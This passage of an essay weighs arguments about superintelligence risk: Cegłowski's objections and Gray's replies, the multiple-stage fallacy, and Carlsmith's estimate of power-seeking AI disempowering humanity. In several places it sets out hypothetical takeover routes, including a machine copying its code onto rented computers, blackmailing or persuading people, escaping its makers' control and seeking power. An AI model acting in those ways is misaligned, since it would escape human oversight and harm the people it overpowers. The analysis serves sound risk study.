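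Gray took this as a charge of equivocation, in which a writer shows that A implies B and that B implies C but uses B in two different senses. He knew of no place where Bostrom had done this, and he thought the debate would barely change if everyone dropped the phrase. People with more working memory do better at almost every demanding mental task. Humans are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, but whatever makes them better evolved to solve quite different problems, and the brain has no separate module for marine engineering. Some abilities are therefore very general, and Gray expected them to help with planning, invention and winning conflicts too.

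Bostrom has an adequate answer on the definition itself. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) had already given the means-to-ends definition that he used in the book. His definition of superintelligence depends on performance alone, so it would cover a machine that beat people at nearly everything through a thousand unrelated tricks. But Cegłowski had also asked whether intelligence can keep rising without some crippling side effect. Gray's examples compare people with mice and people with one another, which provides little evidence about minds above the human range. Cegłowski had no evidence of a trade-off either, and had just granted that there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Hanson's version of the doubt, that there are many separate skills and no single thing to improve, is more damaging because it applies directly to the intelligence explosion.

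Near the end of the talk, Cegłowski returned to the problem, saying that the study of the mind was about as advanced as chemistry was in the seventeenth century. An alchemist might have called both rock and wood "substance", though wood is far more complex. Cegłowski's main example of what people don't understand about minds was consciousness. Gray replied that a machine might achieve its goals flexibly without being conscious, and that its makers might build it without understanding consciousness. This is a good answer about consciousness, but the word "intelligence" may still group together very different things, as "substance" did.

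The comparison doesn't clearly favour the sceptic, though. In Cegłowski's own account, the alchemists' dream came true, and their successors learned to make a metal, two handfuls of which can destroy a city. People who don't understand a subject may underestimate its dangers as easily as they exaggerate them.

### Simple goals and a lazy roommate

The orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that can discuss Shakespeare intelligently while caring only about paper clips. Cegłowski rejected it outright, arguing that complex minds probably have complex motivations and that this may be part of what being intelligent means. He cited a scene from the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which a robot learns that it was built to pass the butter and stares at its hands in despair. He thought a real paper-clip machine would be more likely to write poems about paper clips than to destroy the universe.

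Gray answered that a machine may need a complex understanding of the world to reach its goal, while the goal itself stays simple. A corporation trying to maximise its net present value, for example, has a simple goal but a complicated organisation. If a machine has to choose between writing a poem and building a factory, and ranks them by how many paper clips it expects from each, it will build the factory, however elaborate the argument for the poem. He added that complex or changeable goals need not be humane.

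Bostrom had allowed that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have complex motivations, because they would take up too much memory, but this doesn't prevent a complex system from having a simple goal. He also drew on David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything there is to know about ethics and still have no wish to behave well. Bostrom added that his thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, since a strong enough desire for something else might outweigh any motives that beliefs supplied.

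The orthogonality thesis therefore withstands the objection as a claim about what is possible. One of Cegłowski's other examples even supports it. He said the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who did nothing but lie around playing World of Warcraft and smoking cannabis, so the roommate's intelligence had evidently not given him higher goals.

The thesis leaves open what goals real machines are likely to have and whether they would keep them. The philosopher John Danaher raised the second question in an essay for IEET, a technology ethics institute. Bostrom had suggested that an agent might adopt a new final goal so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. Danaher found the idea odd, but argued that if agents can change their final goals that easily, it is harder for Bostrom to assume elsewhere that those goals are stable and overwhelming.

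Cegłowski used the story of the roommate to attack the premise that an AI would want to improve itself. He said an AI might do little beyond persuading people to bring it brownies. Gray's one specific correction to the talk was on this point. Bostrom claims that self-improvement, where feasible, is a useful subgoal for many different goals, not that every intelligent machine will want to improve itself.

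Cegłowski's wording is closer to Stephen Omohundro's, whose work on the subject Bostrom called pioneering. Omohundro (2008) wrote that "almost all AIs" would have a drive to improve themselves, because a lasting improvement helps a system reach its goals over its entire future. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he called self-improvement in some sense a force of nature and thought that trying to prevent it was hopeless. He argued that if a programmer made a machine feel nauseous whenever it thought about changing its own code, the machine might build another program to do the computations it couldn't do itself.

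Bostrom's 2012 paper is more guarded. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own, and one that finds thinking burdensome may prefer to do less of it. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. But Bostrom also described a special case, in which an agent with more or less unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value its own improvement very highly. Gray's correction matters because one lazy genius is enough to refute a claim about all intelligent agents but is almost no evidence against a claim about many of them. The correction also means that much depends on how many of the machines people build will have unbounded goals.

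Gray thought AI maximisers would be common. He agreed that humans are not maximisers, so engineers might be able to build AI systems that stick to limited tasks. But companies have an obvious reason to want systems that solve more problems faster, and no similar reason to want one that only plays World of Warcraft perfectly. He also thought maximisation is easier to specify than laziness, noting that game theory, economics and AI all describe agents as maximising some function.

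A modest goal might not guarantee modest behaviour either. Bostrom imagined a machine with the goal of making 32 paper clips. Having made them, it could keep checking the number and whether each clip met the specification, gathering more resources for each round of tests. Suppose it is 99.9% sure of success and another test would make it 99.99% sure. The test is worth 0.0009 of a completed task. If testing has no downside and the machine has nothing better to do, it will run the test, and then others worth even less. If every test carries a penalty equal to 0.001 of a completed task, it stops at once. Bostrom himself said the example works only if acquiring resources has no relevant downside for the agent. The roommate was presumably idle because effort had a downside for him, and a designer might be able to give a machine a similar reluctance.

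Neither side has much evidence for what would happen by default. Cegłowski relies on the example of one roommate, and Gray relies on theorists' habit of describing agents as maximisers, which they may do because it makes the mathematics easier. Gray's point about profit is better, although a company can also lose money if its product does far more than the customer asked for. On balance, Gray has the stronger argument, because one company's lazy machine would not stop another company from building an ambitious one.

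### Brain surgery, actual AI and childhood

Cegłowski doubted that a machine could improve itself as the joke robot does. He observed that he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon in history. Brains are too interconnected for that, and he suspected that artificial minds would be too. A hard takeoff requires some feature of the program that the machine can optimise repeatedly, getting better at improving itself each time.

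Gray thought this was one of the obvious differences between people and software. A person who invented a better neuron couldn't install it. If a program found that it could calculate faster by shifting binary digits than by multiplying, it could patch itself and restart. It could also copy its code to make a new program, or acquire more hardware.

Software clearly can change itself in ways that a brain cannot, and a program doesn't need separable parts to run on a faster computer. But Gray's example is a single gain in speed, and an explosion needs gains that lead to further gains. For example, if every redesign makes a machine 10% better, a hundred redesigns make it nearly 14,000 times better. If the first redesign adds 10% and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machine levels off at about 21% better. Recursive self-improvement can produce either result. Gray acknowledged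 in a footnote that hardware and software improvements "can only get you so far", since all the computing power in the universe couldn't crack a 2048-bit encryption key by brute force. He believed that the kind of problem-solving humans do would scale better, for "lots of reasons" that he didn't give.

Cegłowski's objection from actual AI was about the methods that were working in 2016. Researchers were training relatively simple neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and the inner workings of the resulting systems were hard to understand. He saw no way for a machine to tweak itself except by retraining on even more data. Gray replied that this might or might not be true, but that he and his colleagues weren't claiming that superhuman AI was imminent. They thought the problem was important and that researchers could already do useful work on it.

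That reply is about dates, but Cegłowski's objection was about mechanism. If progress depends on collecting ever more data from the world, no machine will get through thousands of generations in a weekend, whether in 2016 or 2060. Gray came closer to answering him elsewhere in his response, where he wrote that people were only starting to use machine learning to make better machine learning and could expect an impressive loop from it. But this was an expectation, whereas Cegłowski could point to the systems of the time. Cegłowski has the better argument here, though only as long as researchers keep using the same methods.

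Cegłowski's other argument about speed was that an AI would need a childhood. Even the smartest people are born helpless and need years of contact with the world and other people. Events in the world take seconds or longer to observe, however fast the observer thinks. The first AI would have only humans to learn from, so it would have to develop at a human pace. He added that childhood gets longer as intelligence increases among animals, so people might have to look after an AI for decades before it was coordinated enough to enslave them.

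Gray countered with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He guessed that the two had played about as many training games, though the program was around two years old and Lee was 33. That guess was far too low for AlphaGo, which had played millions of games against itself. AlphaGo therefore learned much less efficiently than Lee, but it could play so quickly that the number of games it needed mattered little.

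Gray's other example was a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years. That is 100,000 visits, about as many as he estimated Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A year contains about 2,400 such periods, each equal to one doctor's career, so a machine that learned from a year of the service's records would absorb nearly 50,000 years of medical experience.

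These examples show that an AI would not have to grow up at human speed. Many people can gather its experience at once, and after it has learned something, its makers can copy the result. But no quantity of records will show the ten-year effects of a drug that came out last year. A computer can simulate Go exactly because the rules are fixed, but nobody has such a simulator for most of medicine, engineering or politics. Cegłowski's objection is therefore still partly right, because a machine has to wait for a slow process to unfold before it can discover something new about it. This would hold back an intelligence explosion to the extent that the explosion depends on such discoveries.

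### Cats, emus and Gilligan's Island

Cegłowski's most quoted objections concern the power of a superintelligence. He said that Stephen Hawking could spend his entire career studying his cat's psychology and still not talk it into a carrier. Hawking was disabled, but Cegłowski argued that an AI would at first have no body at all and would have to get what it wanted by talking. A vastly superior mind might also be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like cats. Cegłowski then gave the same problem to Albert Einstein, whom he described as burly. Einstein would have had to use force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might have done quite well against him.

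Gray replied that in a modern economy a machine would need only an internet connection to trade shares, send email, hire staff, make telephone calls, rent computers and copy its own code onto them. If it needed to get a cat into a carrier, it could pay somebody to do it. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they cooperate, and they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. A machine could persuade, employ or blackmail a person through text alone.

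The cat objection is the weakest of the eleven. People do get cats into carriers, and they decide where most pet cats live, what they eat and whether they breed. Humans also leave an enormous written record of what they think and want, so a machine would have far more to work with than Hawking had. The argument in *Superintelligence* does not require a machine that wins every encounter. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, makes this point by noting that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite the many limits on human power.

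Cegłowski gave the Emu War as an example of groups of people failing. In his telling, Australia sent motorised troops with machine guns to massacre its emus in the 1930s, and the birds won by scattering and refusing to fight pitched battles. Gray answered that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now have traps, poison and birth control. He added that scientists can introduce a gene into mosquitoes that makes males father only sons, who pass it on until too few females remain to sustain the species.

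The history of the emus supports Gray. In November 1932 the army sent a major and two soldiers to Western Australia with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds to deal with about 20,000 birds. They once mounted a gun on a truck, but the truck couldn't catch the emus and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire. The major eventually claimed 986 kills. The machine guns failed, but people had other methods. Farmers put up fences, and the bounty the state had paid for dead emus since 1923 proved effective, with hunters collecting 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. Cegłowski could fairly say that the more intelligent side may still fail if it chooses a bad method. That is some comfort if people would notice a machine's failed attempt and could switch it off.

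Cegłowski argued that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation and its culture more than to individual minds. One of his examples was *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways, including a brilliant professor who makes a radio out of coconuts but never manages to build a boat. He also said that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make a microchip.

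Gray thought this was backwards, because software can pool its abilities far better than people can. He suggested imagining a single server rack that held several villages of Einsteins, one on each blade. They could start with everything humanity knows, share each new skill immediately, and multiply whenever they got more hardware.

This answers the point about lone geniuses. But Intel's designers would be stuck on the island because they had no factories, mines or suppliers, and a million copies of them would be stuck there too. Magnus Vinding develops this side of the objection in Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*—

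an essay on how people and tools together design new machines. Human ingenuity is only one component of that system, he argues, and computers already contribute calculations that no person could do. He borrows the example of Intel from the writer Ramez Naam, who treats the company as a self-improving superintelligence of a kind. Intel uses computers to design better computers, and the result has been continued growth without an abrupt explosion.

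An AI wouldn't be stranded on an island, because it could order parts and hire people, as Gray said. But while it did so, it would depend on the civilisation it was supposed to overpower, and it would have to wait for factories and deliveries. The Gilligan's Island argument is the best of Cegłowski's objections about power. It gives a reason to expect an AI to gain power more slowly, with more chances for people to intervene, though it doesn't show that people would use those chances.

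### "Slavic pessimism"

Cegłowski's remaining objection was that people can't build anything right. They can't even build a secure webcam, so he saw no hope that they could solve ethics and program the answer into a self-improving machine, especially if they get only one chance. He cited Ethereum, a project to turn contract law into software, where someone exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars. Earlier in the talk, he had read out Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and invited the audience to write the code.

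Gray agreed that this was a good reason not to try. He wrote that a sensible plan should not require solving ethics or getting everything right the first time. He favoured research on machines that pursue limited tasks, have little effect on anything else and accept correction from their operators.

Slavic pessimism fails as an argument against worrying because it supports Bostrom's claim that a machine's makers may fail to give it acceptable goals. It would count against the risk only if human incompetence also kept people from building a superintelligence. Cegłowski's examples suggest it wouldn't, because engineers often make a system powerful before they make it safe. An insecure webcam still transmits pictures, and the flawed Ethereum software still moved large sums of money, though to the wrong person.

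The objection does count against one proposed solution, a complete set of values that must work on the first attempt. Gray's alternative is less demanding, but in 2017 it was a list of research problems with no finished method. The alternative is also hard to reconcile with his answer about the roommate, where he argued that commercial pressure would push companies away from limited systems.

### What would change Gray's mind

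Gray ended by looking for cruxes, propositions that one side believes and the other doesn't, and that would bring the first side round if it gave them up. He wrote that he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski's arguments if he stopped believing any of these five:

1. An agent can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
2. Other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power.
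3. A machine can use computational ability to improve itself, and the resulting feedback loop can double its ability in a matter of weeks, or at any rate in much less than a year.
4. Companies stand to profit greatly from building autonomous agents that more or less maximise whatever objective people give them.
5. Human empathy, moral reasoning and restraint depend partly on specialised features of the brain, so a general problem solver would be simpler to build without empathy than with it.

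Gray said that the list was incomplete and that he and Cegłowski would need a longer exchange to agree on one. Most of it concerns goals and power, which are missing from Cegłowski's six premises. Cegłowski disputed the proposition about benevolence by arguing that complex minds have complex motivations, and his examples of cats and emus bear on the one about power. He didn't discuss whether companies have reason to build maximising agents. In his example of the despairing butter robot, he assumed that humanlike feelings come with intelligence, which Gray's fifth proposition denies. Gray gave little support for that proposition beyond suggesting that mirror neurons might matter to human social reasoning without being essential to a machine's.

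The proposition about doubling times is the most precise of the five and the one Gray's replies support least. A machine whose ability doubles every month is 4,096 times as capable after a year, while one whose ability doubles every two years is about 1.4 times as capable. Cegłowski's arguments from childhood, actual AI and Gilligan's Island all give reasons to expect the slower rate, and Gray never derived a rate of his own. Bostrom's argument doesn't need doubling times measured in weeks, because it also allows for a rise lasting a few years. Evidence of a slow feedback loop would therefore bring Gray much closer to Cegłowski's position but leave much of Bostrom's argument intact.

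## Does a long chain of premises make the conclusion improbable?

Someone who thinks each of Cegłowski's six premises likely can still doubt that all six are true. The arithmetic behind this doubt is the product rule. For three premises A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Here P(B | A) means the probability of B if A is true. Suppose an argument has six steps, and each has the same probability once the earlier ones have come true. The product falls quickly:

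| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% |

A reader who gives every step four chances in five should therefore bet against the whole chain, at odds of nearly three to one.

The number of premises matters less than how doubtful they are, so counting them does little to show that the conclusion is improbable. Ten premises at 0.9 have a 35% chance of all being true, while two premises at 0.2 have only a 4% chance. Cegłowski himself accepted four of his six premises, and a premise that nobody seriously doubts barely lowers the probability of the conclusion.

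People often go wrong by multiplying the probability that each premise has on its own. If two premises each have a probability of 0.5 and are independent, the chance of both is 0.25. But if B has a probability of 0.9 once A is true, the chance of both is 0.45. (B can still be an even bet overall, provided its probability drops to 0.1 when A is false.)

Many premises about superintelligence are connected like this. A person may doubt that a machine could overpower humanity mainly because they doubt that any machine will become much smarter than people. Someone who lowers both probabilities because of that one doubt has counted it twice. One premise can also make another less likely. If early machines cause expensive accidents, governments have more reason to restrict later ones, which may make a catastrophe less likely.

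### What exactly does each premise claim?

The probability of a premise also depends on how strongly it is worded. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) praised the opening chapters of Bostrom's book but found serious flaws in the rest. He guessed from the book's tone that Bostrom thought disaster at least as likely as not, and he attributed four assumptions to him. MIRI replied in February 2015 that these assumptions were stronger than anything Bostrom had claimed.

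| The assumption, in Davis's version | MIRI's correction |
|---|---|
| Intelligence is a potentially infinite quantity with a single scale | Bostrom says it is finite, and uses a single scale only to simplify |
| A large gain in intelligence necessarily brings a correspondingly large gain in power | Only practical abilities matter, and the link need not be strict |
| A superintelligence would be virtually omnipotent | It needs a decisive advantage over people, which is much less |
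| Intelligence is more or less easy to achieve, and ethics is really hard | Bostrom never calls building intelligence easy |

The difference affects the arithmetic because a stronger claim can never be more probable than a weaker one that it implies. An omnipotent machine could defeat humanity, but so could a less powerful one. Suppose a reader gives omnipotence a 5% chance and a decisive advantage a 30% chance, and gives the rest of the argument a 20% chance in either case. The product is 1% with Davis's premise and 6% with MIRI's. If the disaster requires only the weaker premise, Davis's version understates its probability by a factor of six.

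Weakening a premise improves an argument only if the conclusion still follows. Davis was sure Bostrom would call the single scale of intelligence a simplification, but wrote that without it there was much less reason to expect a quick rise from human to superhuman intelligence. MIRI answered with a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that avoids the word "intelligence". In this version, if people can build systems that program better than they do, those systems can build even better programmers. If skill at programming correlates with skill at other kinds of reasoning, those other skills should grow too unless something stops them.

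Chalmers's version doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, but it needs different skills to improve together. MIRI divided the matter into five questions: whether the first superintelligence will come from a self-improving system, whether one of its improving skills will drive much of the improvement, whether the gains will speed up or keep stalling, whether they will carry over to other skills that matter, and how fast all this will happen. Replacing one bold premise with several modest ones makes the argument more precise, but a sceptic can again assign a probability to each answer and multiply them.

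Beyond wording, Davis and MIRI disagreed about how much power greater intelligence and speed would give a machine. Davis observed that an elephant's much larger brain has not given it mastery over mice, and wondered whether a superintelligence might likewise fail to gain mastery over people. He also argued that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine can eventually do all the same things. MIRI replied that saving time is the danger, because a machine that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. In a footnote, MIRI conceded that a discovery requiring a new particle accelerator would still have to wait until somebody built one.

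Davis and MIRI also disagreed about ethics. Davis reasoned that a machine able to manipulate people must already understand their morality, and he saw no technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. He suggested choosing some admirable dead people and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. MIRI gave Bostrom's answer, that a machine can understand morality without caring about it, and added that a programmer would still have to turn the instruction into code. A reader who agrees with Davis will give a low probability to the premise that designers fail to control a machine's goals, and correcting the premise's wording will not raise that probability much.

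*Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone with little connection to MIRI, judged that Davis had not significantly misrepresented the book. MIRI called his review one of the more substantive critiques it had seen. MIRI's complaint was strongest about omnipotence, where Davis's wording does require more than the argument needs.

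### Donald Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump would have to survive six stages, which Silver called the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. If he had a 50% chance of surviving each stage, he would have a 1.6% chance of surviving all six. Trump won the nomination the following year.

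Yudkowsky used this forecast in 2016 to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a website of explanations, describes it as listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them into a misleadingly small answer. Several separate mistakes can contribute:

- The forecaster uses probabilities that don't take the earlier stages as given.
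- The forecaster tries to take them as given, but doesn't revise far enough. It is hard to imagine Trump winning four stages and then believe in him as much as someone who has watched him do it.
- Some stages turn out to be unnecessary. Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight in the sixth.
- People prefer middling probabilities, so each extra stage pushes the product down. A motivated sceptic can also keep adding stages.

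Arbital's argument rests on Trump's chances in late March 2016, not on his eventual victory, and it allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August 2015. By late March, Trump had passed four of Silver's stages. Silver's figures for the remaining two implied a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5), but prediction markets gave him 75%. That price is consistent with roughly an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention if he did. A forecaster afraid of overconfidence might have hesitated to give probabilities that high.

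The comparison is slightly unfair to Silver. In August he had to average over every way Trump might get through four stages, including narrowly. By March, market prices could reflect how Trump had done it and which rivals were left. Still, small errors at each stage can explain a large error in the total. In a passage reprinted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Six equal stages give 10% if each has a probability of 68%, and 15% if each has 73%. An error of about 20 percentage points at each stage was therefore enough to make Silver's total a fifth or less of the figure he later considered appropriate.

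By early January 2016 he had also raised his forecast for Trump from 2% to 12% or 13%, as Fortune (2016) reported. Crossing off two stages at 50% each would have raised the original figure only to about 6%, so he was evidently giving Trump better odds at the remaining stages too.

In explaining what went wrong, Silver blamed the numbers more than the stages. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he said the early forecasts had been educated guesses with no statistical model behind them, which "may have been most of the problem". He admitted that they were overconfident, but pointed out that a single nomination is a poor test of a probability, since events with a 2% chance still happen about once in 50 attempts.

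Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of his chances of revival through cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Kaufman defended his method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replying that he had used conditional probabilities, as he had explained in a footnote to the estimate. He had also considered other routes to revival and thought them too unlikely to matter. He said he wasn't a motivated sceptic, because he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

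Kaufman agreed that forecasters struggle to imagine that the earlier stages have really happened. But he thought two examples were too few to discredit the method. He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps by multiplying the share who get through each one, which he said works much better than guessing the total directly.

His example shows that multiplying the probabilities is valid. The product rule is a theorem, and anyone who rejects it has contradictory beliefs. But a business can watch thousands of people and measure how many drop out at each step, which nobody can do for an intelligence explosion. Breaking a question into parts helps forecasters who know more about the parts than about the whole, and it is hard to be sure that anyone does for superintelligence.

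### Several routes to the same disaster

The product rule gives the probability that every listed premise is true. The conclusion may be more likely than that if it could come about in another way. Some defenders of Bostrom think the case for AI risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough to reach the conclusion. Kaj Sotala catalogued such routes in a 2018 book chapter on disjunctive scenarios. For example, a machine might become dangerous after a sudden or gradual rise in its capabilities, and it might escape its makers' control or be given power by them.

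With three independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the way to find the total is to multiply the chances of avoiding them:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 27%

If a disaster could happen by any of three independent routes, each with a 10% chance, its total probability is about 27%, nearly three times that of any single route. Refuting one route lowers the total only to 19%.

But the routes are seldom independent. Suppose that all three require a machine capable of overpowering humanity, which has a 20% chance of being built, and that each route has a 50% chance if it is built. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one occurs is now 17.5%. That chance can't exceed 20%, however many such routes we add, because they all require the machine.

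Bostrom lists several ways to build a superintelligence. Having several makes his first step more probable, but it doesn't show that the resulting machine would have inhumane goals or that nobody could stop it.

Listing many routes to a disaster can inflate a risk estimate, much as listing many stages can shrink one. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a total risk of about 40%, and a worried writer can always add more. People who are reluctant to assign any route a probability below 5% will produce an alarming total for almost any disaster.

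Soares has suggested reversing the argument by listing the premises that survival requires. For instance, engineers would have to learn how to control the machines, and then every company able to build one would have to use what they had learned. If survival needs five such things, each 80% likely, its chance is 33% and the risk is 67%. If disaster needs five things, each also 80% likely, the risk is 33%. These results can't both be right, since the chances of disaster and survival must add up to 100%. Someone who finds both lists persuasive has inconsistent estimates and has to decide which items are really necessary.

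### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and assigned a probability to each step of the argument. He placed less weight than Bostrom on a sudden rise in AI capabilities and did not assume that a single machine would come to dominate the world.

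His argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And their model includes a reasonably accurate picture of what they could do with power over people. He called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Each of his six premises takes the earlier ones as true:

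1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of those in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
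6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be: 95%.

As the premises accumulate, the product falls from 65% to 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%. Carlsmith rounded it to 5%.

He gave reasons for most of the numbers. He gave the incentives premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised programs might do the work without an overall planner. On the third premise, he expected full control of a system's goals to be very difficult, but thought careful training and limits on what a system could do might be enough in practice. He allowed a 35% chance that no system would cause the trillion dollars of damage, partly because smaller accidents would probably come first and give people time to react. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought it far from inevitable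 that damage on that scale would lead to humans losing all power.

Carlsmith tried to guard against the multiple-stage fallacy. He rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This was a weak test, because he had deliberately made the two versions agree and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also warned that a shorter list can hide steps that still have to happen. Because a catastrophe could occur even if some of the six premises were false, he treated the product of their probabilities as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

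The 5% was a rough estimate. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, but modest changes would be enough. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% brings the product to just over 10%, and none of these differs from his original figure by more than 12 percentage points.

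### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the argument. The philosopher Christian Tarsney's estimate was 3.5%, close to Carlsmith's, while Soares's was 77%. The company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and Carlsmith published their combined answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

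| Premise | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 40% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 40% |
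| Product | 5.1% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. Most of the disagreement was about the later premises. The superforecasters thought a machine that caused great damage would very probably fail to disempower humanity, and they were much less sure than he was that disempowerment would ruin the future. Carlsmith considered that last question largely ethical and saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. If they had accepted his 95% for that premise, the product of their probabilities would have risen only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

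The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain the gap, but it could also arise without anyone reasoning badly, because the figures are medians, and multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. Suppose three people give two premises probabilities of 10% and 100%, 100% and 10%, and 20% and 20%. Their products are 10%, 10% and 4%, with a median of 10%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives only 4%.

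Carlsmith said he had moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to a question about 2070. But he counted their lower estimates as a reason to trust his own judgement less.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares also multiplied probabilities, giving the premises of a three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, which come to 77%. He thought even this was probably too low, because he had made quick estimates without fully allowing for the multiple-stage fallacy and because disaster might come by a route that didn't fit the premises. But he acknowledged that the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% pointed to real disagreement about the world. Carlsmith's own three-premise version gave less than 5%, so the number of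 premises can't explain the gap. Soares expected much more trouble at each premise, although he would have given people much better odds if human-level AI arrived after 2070.

### The premise about power

Assigning a probability to each premise shows where people disagree, but it doesn't provide evidence for those probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, has focused on the claim that capable machines would seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he raised five challenges to the mathematical results researchers had offered to support that claim.

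Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues more broadly that the whole argument needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one strong enough. The strong version says that machines would pursue power until people had none left, while a more modest version says only that power would be useful for many goals. The modest version is easy to believe but doesn't establish the strong one, just as many people would like more money but very few rob a bank to get it.

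As with Davis and MIRI, a writer who weakens a premise to make it more credible has to check what still follows from it. If "machines would find power useful" gets 95% where a stronger wording got 40%, the next step, from usefulness to an actual attempt to disempower humanity, needs a lower probability to account for the doubt removed from the premise. A careful estimate would give the same product either way, but a reader may accept the weak claim because it is obvious and then treat the strong one as established.

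Thorstad's criticism could have a large effect on Carlsmith's calculation. If it persuaded a reader to cut the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 6.5% and leave the others unchanged, the overall probability would drop from 5% to 0.5%. The criticism doesn't prove that machines won't seek power, since a claim can be true even if a defence of it fails.

People were still arguing about the method ten years after Yudkowsky named the fallacy. One blogger divided the case for doom into five stages and arrived at a low probability, and a critic accused him of committing the fallacy. The critic also pointed out that five stages at 90% each give a 59% chance of disaster, and five at 80% give about one in three.

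## Judging the argument by the people who believe it

Carlsmith, Soares and the superforecasters all gave reasons for their numbers, and a listener who can't tell whose reasons are better may look for another way to decide. In his talk, Cegłowski suggested looking at the believers. He described visitors in funny robes and beads who come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". A householder who takes the inside view asks how they know, and after an hour is completely persuaded. But the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, which in the householder's experience suggests a cult. On the outside view, that is reason enough to close the door, even if nobody can find the flaw in the argument.

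Cegłowski had personal reasons for wanting such a rule. In his twenties he used to drive home through the Vermont forests listening to Art Bell, a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. He would arrive terrified, or pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was very easy to persuade, and said that AI scenarios gave him the same feeling.

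### Epistemic learned helplessness

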